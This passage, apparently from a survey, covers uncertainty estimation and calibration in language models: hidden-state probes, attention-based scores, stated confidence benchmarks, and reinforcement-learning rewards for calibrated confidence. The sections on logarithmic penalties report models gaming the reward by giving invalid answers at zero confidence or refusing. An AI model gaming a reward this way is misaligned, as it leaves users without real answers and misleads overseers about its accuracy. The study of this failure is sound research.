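On question sets like those in their training data, semantic entropy probes and correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well. On other question sets, the semantic entropy probes' average AUROC was 0.022 to 0.105 higher, depending on the model and answer length. They still did worse than sampling ten extra answers. Like semantic entropy itself, they probably also miss mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues showed that correctness probes can learn to recognise some of these mistakes.

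### Shortcuts and transfer

A probe can score well by detecting the type of question. The biomedical question set, one of four that Kossen and colleagues used, contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because they have few possible answers. Even probes on the early layers of Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy very well on this set, probably because they only had to detect yes-or-no questions.

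Mixing tasks creates a similar problem. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right on one task and 50% on another, and a probe gives every answer on the first task the same high score and every answer on the second the same low one. The probe's AUROC is 0.5 within each task but 0.74 on a test set with equal numbers of answers from both. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a smaller gap in practice for a probe that detects claims a supplied document doesn't support. The probe scored 0.894 on the pooled data but 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks.

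The probe in that paper reads the hidden states of a second, open model as it processes the finished answer, so it also works on text from closed models. But each probe works with only one reading model and one layer, and changing the reading model requires extracting new hidden states and training again.

How well probes transfer depends on what changes. *HACK* (2025) varied only the prompt setting that led models into errors, and probes trained in other settings scored within 5% of those trained in the test setting. By contrast, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of true and false statements and concluded that models' internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. Transfer to a different task is harder still. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* compared its own label-free method with several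 trained on labelled answers. The trained methods did slightly better on data similar to their training data but much worse on average on other data.

### Distance from familiar inputs

Because probes can fail on unfamiliar inputs, it helps to detect such inputs separately. One way is to save the hidden states of many training inputs, compute their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix Σ, and measure how far a new hidden state *h* lies from them. The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this variation into account:

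$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose each hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that differs from the mean by 10 in only the first number has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. An input that differs by 5 in only the second has a distance of 5, which is very unusual, even though its straight-line distance from the mean is smaller.

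The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad collection of general text, so a hidden state doesn't count as unfamiliar just because it would be unusual in any text. Ou and colleagues list both distances as single-pass methods that need little computation and no further training. Both need many reference inputs. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, Σ has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 examples, so smaller collections require a simplified version. The training data of a large language model is rarely public, so a developer may have to use a sample of typical inputs instead.

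Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to errors. A sum written as a sea shanty is unusual but may be easy to answer. A model can also make errors on questions that look ordinary, such as one about a popular misconception.

### A drop in attention

Attention weights can also indicate uncertainty about individual words. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked what King Henry holds in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The model wrote "falcon", although the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One attention head normally gave a lot of weight to the preceding token, but this weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

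The paper's method, RAUQ, selects the head in each layer that gives the preceding token the most weight on average. The first token's confidence is its probability *p*₁. Each later token's confidence combines its own probability, the selected head's attention weight *a*, and the previous token's confidence:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

For ordinary pretrained models, α is 0.2. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and the attention weight is 0.8, the second token's confidence is 0.76. If the attention weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.25 although the token's probability is unchanged. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer and takes the highest result from the middle third of the layers.

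RAUQ added 0.3% to the time Llama 3.1 8B took per answer, compared with 450% for semantic entropy. Its prediction rejection ratio averaged 0.41 over twelve data sets. An earlier attention score reached only 0.14, even after the researchers improved it by selecting heads in the same way, so most of RAUQ's success depends on combining attention with token probabilities. For chat models, α is 0.9, which leaves attention a small role, and a measure based on token entropy replaces the probability. RAUQ also missed many common misconceptions.

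Uncertainty is harder to estimate for long texts than for short answers. RAUQ's ratio for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.52 on trivia, between 0.37 and 0.46 on three sets of summaries, and 0.24 on medical questions. RAUQ scores whole texts, but a reader would often rather know which words are wrong. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) therefore trains detectors to label each token as the start of an error, the continuation of one, or correct. Errors cover 6% of the tokens in one of its test sets, 29% in another and 59% in the third. Accuracy is a poor measure of these detectors, because one that never found an error would still label 94% of the tokens correctly in the first set and 41% in the third.

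Azaria and Mitchell note that long replies pose another difficulty because the hidden state at any point also reflects earlier statements, some true and some false. They suggest subtracting the hidden state recorded after the previous statement, but they didn't test this.

### What each stage adds

Each stage of the computation loses information, so signals from deeper inside the network should in theory be more useful. Adding up the components' updates loses their separate contributions, just as a total of 5 could come from 2 + 3 or 4 + 1. The final normalisation removes the overall size of the hidden state, so doubling every number in it doesn't change the token probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

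In November 2026, Liang and colleagues measured how much this matters for predicting whether an answer is correct. They used three models and 3,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about particular people, places and works) and the multiple-choice test MMLU. Each model gave one greedy answer and 20 sampled ones. The researchers trained small classifiers on four sets of features, each containing the one before:

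- Meanings: eight numbers from the sampled answers, including semantic entropy and the size of the largest group.
- Token probabilities: ten more numbers from the greedy answer, such as mean token entropy.
- Hidden state: the state at the answer's last token in layer 17, compressed to between 128 and 512 numbers.
- Component updates: attention patterns and the size of each layer's update, also compressed.

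The table gives the AUROC as the classifiers received more features.

| Questions and model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden state | + component updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
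| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The scores mostly rise from left to right, but only slightly. One reason is that the discarded information often has little to do with correctness. For example, variation in wording among answers with the same meaning was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Other discarded information is redundant. The part of the hidden state that barely affects the token scores predicted correctness well by itself but added almost nothing when combined with the rest.

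The classifiers also can't use all the information they receive. In three places in the table, adding features lowered the score, which could not happen with a perfect classifier and unlimited training data. Compression removed some detail too, especially about individual attention heads, so the last column may understate how much information the component updates contain.

### Whether models know more than they say

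Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model may "know" that a statement it has just written is false. Their probe on OPT was right 71% of the time, compared with 54% for asking OPT directly with a few labelled examples in the prompt. But the probe was trained on about 5,000 labelled statements and the prompt contained at most five, so the extra examples may explain part of the gap.

Liang and colleagues' experiment is a fairer test because all the classifiers learned from the same labelled answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the hidden state raised the AUROC by 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA, and it helped most with errors the model made confidently. In the other seven comparisons, it added 0.008 or less. Hidden states therefore contain some information about errors that the outputs lack, but in these tests the amount was small and depended on the model. The comparison used outputs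 from 20 samples, so a probe could be more useful when only one answer is available.

Another possibility is that probes only pick up visible features of the text. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested 202 such features. The features predicted whether a model's second attempt at a question would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.585, and added nothing to simple measures such as stated confidence and the answer's average log probability.

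Azaria and Mitchell also suggest that a model might write something its own hidden states indicate is false because it generates words one at a time and can't revise them. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", but Pluto is one of the two largest. The word "smallest" was plausible when Pluto still counted as a planet, but it left few true ways to finish the sentence. A probe at the last token can use the whole sentence, which wasn't available when the model generated each word.

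## Confidence the model states, and training that improves it

A model's stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is its reply when asked how sure it is. Getting this reply takes only a prompt and a few extra tokens, whereas reading hidden states requires full access to the model. But a model learns to write such statements the same way it learns to write any other text, so they may not match how often its answers are correct.

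### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number along with the answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to each multiple-choice question that asks for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. In the instruction, 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options.

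Another method is to give the model the question and its proposed answer in a new prompt, and have it judge whether the answer is true or false. The estimate, called P(True), is the probability of the token "True". If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18, dividing 0.72 by their sum gives a confidence of 0.8. Kadavath and colleagues used this method in the same 2022 paper in which they trained a model to predict its success from the question alone. P(True) requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with text-only access. The way the prompt presents the answer can also affect the estimate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

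One can also ask a model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. For the capital of Australia, it might list Canberra at 0.7, Sydney at 0.2 and Melbourne at 0.1. Only one of these can be right, so probabilities that add up to more than 1 are overconfident.

Models also express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "probably". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) mentions that Band and colleagues trained models to write long texts with hedges that help readers make decisions. Hedges are hard to score because researchers must first convert them into numbers, and readers may interpret the same phrase differently. A fixed list of phrases makes scoring easier. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used both a scale with ten labelled levels and one from 0 to 100. On one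 question set, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100 on the numerical scale, so those numbers were almost useless for ranking the answers.

### Early findings

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of the early studies. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of chat models trained with human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models usually stated too much confidence, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

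These findings are compatible. Post-training can distort token probabilities so much that stated confidence is the better of the two and still too high.

### Multiple-choice tests of recent models

Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports all gave results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration.

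ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, is an independent test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 200 private questions are split equally among four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

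Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, although they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the last column of the table gives the score each participant would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
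|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three scores are almost equal, but the volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than the two models and compensated with more informative confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score depends more on its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating the same well-chosen confidence for every question. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

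Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and more reasoning mostly helped. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, possibly because some wrong options were easy to rule out.

One person wrote all the questions and another provided the only human result, so the test doesn't show how models compare with people in general. It also mixes very different types of question, so a model can do fairly well by recognising each question's type. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3.1 family, and later ones may be better calibrated.

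### Forecasts on open mathematical problems

Stated confidence was much less accurate on problems at the limit of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. For each one, the model had to state its probability of finding a proof or disproof, which had to be at least 50%. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, using search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

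The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or had faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs. Its average stated probability of solving a problem was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
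|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave a confidence of at least 0.75, but only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from trying the highest-ranked problems first.

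The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.91, which is too narrow because the same argument solved several linked problems.

The way the problems were chosen probably exaggerated the overconfidence. Anyone who picks the problems that look easiest from a large set will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated. The request for 100 problems with a chance of at least 50% also ruled out lower estimates. The overconfidence might be smaller on problems that someone else had chosen.

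### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may measure how likely a model is to keep an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran tested this in two steps. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about a second step. Kumaran then showed the model its answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to an imaginary user and replacing it with "I don't know".

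The study computed two AUROCs from the same confidence ratings, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers the model kept from answers it withdrew. It covered eight models, four question sets and several prompts. On average, the AUROC for keeping an answer was 0.16 higher than the AUROC for correctness. The two AUROCs didn't reliably differ when computed from the probability of the answer token. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, this probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

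The gap alone proves little, because if a model kept every answer it rated above 60%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, however badly they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that didn't reason, the remainder predicted which answers the model kept with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as chance.

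Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of commitment. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, in which stated confidence estimates correctness with a persistent error, and the same error influences the later decision. In both explanations, part of the stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Evidence from the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B suggests that stated confidence is a signal distinct from token probabilities. A probe on the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the second prompt, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withdraw that answer. A probe for correctness at the same place reached only 0.66. Pushing the hidden states toward those typical of low stated confidence made the model withdraw more answers, even after the researcher removed the part that stated confidence shared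 with token probabilities.

Stated confidence still carries some information about whether an answer is correct. It matters most in models that reason before answering, because the probability of their answer token indicates little about correctness. In four of seven comparisons on these models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did. However, withholding answers with low stated confidence is a less independent check than it seems, because the model tends to withdraw the same answers anyway.

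### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Many developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025 about both training and tests, since most tests also give no credit for "I don't know".

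A penalty for errors changes the calculation. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, write the expected reward with a penalty of λ as

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty the threshold is 0, with a penalty of 1 it is 0.5, and with a penalty of 3 it is 0.75. Such rewards can train a model to decline, but they teach it only whether *p* is above or below the threshold.

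The right-or-wrong reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one stated with 10%, so training doesn't correct overconfidence.

### A reward for both accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the reward. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

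$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a true chance *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average, and an answer that is sure to be wrong earns 0 even if the model states a confidence of 0.

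### When a wrong answer earns more

This last property depends on the penalty. The logarithmic score, another common way to score probabilities, also rewards truthful confidence for any given answer. If it replaces the Brier score, a correct answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). With truthful confidence, the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.5 this is −0.19. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, scores ln 1 = 0, so it does better on average than a sincere attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65.

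Damani and colleagues prove when this problem can arise. If the stated confidence equals the true chance *p* of being correct, preventing the problem requires a bonus for a correct answer that is at least the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong at that confidence. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

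A bounded penalty can also be too large relative to its bonus. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for truthful confidence is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. Conversely, the logarithmic score becomes safe if one reduces its weight enough and keeps confidence away from 0 and 1.

The problem sometimes occurs in training. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game in which a model sees up to five random draws and predicts the next. Trained with the Brier score, the model predicted correctly 34% of the time. Trained with the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't fail this way and was only slightly worse than the one trained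 with the Brier score.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a logarithmic penalty in RLCR frequently led to very low confidence and refusals to answer. The paper's method applies the confidence reward only to the part of the output that states the confidence, so the reward can't affect the answer. With this change, the logarithmic penalty worked well, although accuracy rose more slowly than with the Brier score.

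Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, training small models with many rewards. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training. In the altered version of HotpotQA, they removed two paragraphs at random, which makes a question harder if the model needed those paragraphs to answer it.

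| Reward | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard | Advanced mathematics, easy | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 53% | 66% |
| Correctness and Brier, as in RLCR | 63% | 20% | 51% | 65% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53% | 10% | 0% | 65% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20% | 2% | 0% | 65% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, the faulty rewards did more damage on hard questions, where the model is least likely to be right. They had little effect on ordinary HotpotQA. But they also did little harm on a second set of mathematics problems, even on the hard ones, which the model usually got wrong. The theory shows which outputs earn the most reward, though training may never lead the model to produce them.

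For the same reason, a sound reward doesn't guarantee a good result. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed several rewards that encourage both accuracy and truthful confidence, but penalise small errors in one direction more than the other. Models trained with rewards that were harsher on overconfidence mostly became less overconfident. But one of these rewards lowered accuracy on the easy advanced mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives no incentive for wrong answers.

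### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing paragraphs needed to answer many of them. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of factual, scientific, common-sense and mathematical questions. The separate classifier in the table is a second language model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

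| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward and separate classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

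RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over the separate classifier was larger on the other question sets than on HotpotQA. But an ECE of 0.21 is still high.

The average token probability of the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than RLCR's. Its ECE was 0.36, but the study didn't test whether temperature scaling would have corrected this. On the other datasets its AUROC was only 0.60, so RLCR is clearly better at ranking answers only when the questions are unlike those in training.

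In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched this ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67. The improvement varied with the starting model. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis of possible errors. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR at test time raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut output length by more than half.

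A model can appear well calibrated on a single test set even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. This happened with the ordinary model on CommonsenseQA, where every method answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The model stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question in every test set, and this happened to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

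Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences were consistent with one another. They sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the totals for RLCR were close to 1, as they should be. On unfamiliar questions they were often above 1, which means the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The ordinary model's totals were further from 1.

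### The narrow range of stated values

A reward can correct a model's stated confidence only if the model tries different values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three recent open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers was also concentrated at a few high values.

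This concentration persisted when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Training lowered the ECE but didn't raise the AUROC. The model mostly switched between a few common values, which brought its average confidence closer to its average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

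The cause lies in how reinforcement learning updates a model. If the model states the value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, that value earns *uᵢ* on average, and the average over all values is *J*, then the update to the score of value *i* is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The factor π*ᵢ* makes the update small for values that the model rarely states, even if stating them would bring a much higher reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states either 0.95 or 0.3. The update in favour of 0.3 is about 0.11 if the model states 0.3 half the time, but only about 0.004, or 25 times smaller, if it states 0.3 1% of the time.

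Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add a stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT, that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence. For each training question, they sample 50 answers and compute the share that are correct. The target confidence for an answer is the average of this share and the answer's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the share is 0.4, so the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The targets still average 0.4 over the 50 answers, so they remain calibrated for the question as a whole.

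Many questions are so easy or so hard that the 50 answers are all correct or all wrong, and 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore select the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence from every example but the reasoning only from correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. On 16 sets of mathematical and general reasoning questions, starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

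### Confidence in the reasoning

RLCR scores only the model's confidence in its final answer, but a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second number, *r*, for its confidence that the reasoning is correct. Their reward is the RLCR reward minus a further penalty:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

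When the answer is correct, the penalty discourages the model from being much more confident in the answer than in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it discourages high confidence in the reasoning. No one checks the reasoning, so *r* is only the model's own claim.

The table compares the methods after training on mathematics. The other questions test general reasoning and factual knowledge.

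| Model and method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Other questions, accuracy | Other questions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
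| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

On mathematics, RLCR lowered the accuracy of the Llama model, a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, by more than seven percentage points, whereas RL-ARC lowered it by less than three. RL-ARC also produced better calibration than RLCR in every comparison, although the difference for Qwen3-8B on mathematics was only 0.01. Ranking improved less consistently. On the other questions, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B but stayed at 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is barely better than chance.

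Some of the improvement in calibration may come from a general push toward lower confidence. Unlike RLCR, RL-ARC doesn't earn the most reward when *q* equals the true chance. If both weights are 1, the expected reward is highest at

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}, \qquad r = pq$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right then has the highest expected score at a stated confidence of 0.4. This bias is useful as long as training leaves models overconfident, but a model that reached the optimum would be underconfident.

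## How the methods compare, and where the tests mislead

Most results come from researchers testing their own method against a few older ones, and each study uses different models and questions. Broader comparisons run many methods under the same conditions. LM-Polygraph, a software library with standard versions of the main methods, has made these comparisons easier.

### A comparison of 21 methods

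Ou and colleagues compared sixteen methods that score direct answers and five that use the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They ranked the methods overall by averaging seven metrics. The two graph-based measures of agreement ranked highest, with sequence probability (the product of the token probabilities) close behind. Methods that ask the model to judge its own answer came next.

This ranking is based on four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and leaves out the one large model in the study, DeepSeek-V3. The table gives AUROCs averaged over those four models when they answered directly.

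| Method | Trivia | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph degree | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On trivia, the degree measure scored far higher than sequence probability for both Llama models, but lower for Qwen3-4B (0.76 compared with 0.85).

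Many methods were near chance on mathematics, probably because the small models could hardly do the problems without writing out their steps. Answering directly, Qwen3-1.7B got only about 2% right. When it reasoned first, it got about 70%, and the AUROC of the degree measure rose from 0.46 to 0.88. DeepSeek-V3 was better at answering directly, and six of the seven methods tested on it reached AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.81. However, the degree measure reached only 0.57 on trivia and 0.41 on programming for DeepSeek-V3. The degree measure did best on small models, but it may therefore be a poor choice for a large one.

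The ranking also counts the same result twice when it combines its metrics. One metric is the average accuracy as the system declines more questions, and another is the average error rate along the same curve, so the two always add up to 1.

The methods also don't seem to have scored the same answers. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the average accuracy along the curve was 0.31 for stated confidence and 0.38 for P(True), but at most 0.06 for every other method. Only about 4% of the ordinary answers were right, so even a perfect ordering of them would give an average of about 0.17. The answers used for stated confidence and P(True) must have been more accurate, which raises those two methods' scores on several of the metrics.

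### How a test decides that an answer is correct

A comparison also depends on how it labels answers right or wrong. For free text, many papers count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Its precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, its recall is the same length divided by the length of the reference, and its F1 score combines the two:

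$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The recall is 1 but the precision is 1/6, so the F1 score is 0.29. With a common threshold of 0.5, the test marks this correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "The capital is Canberra", the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.6, so the test marks it as correct.

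*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods on four models with about 7 billion parameters and four question sets, applying seven correctness measures to the same answers. Both the AUROCs and the ranking of the methods changed with the correctness measure.

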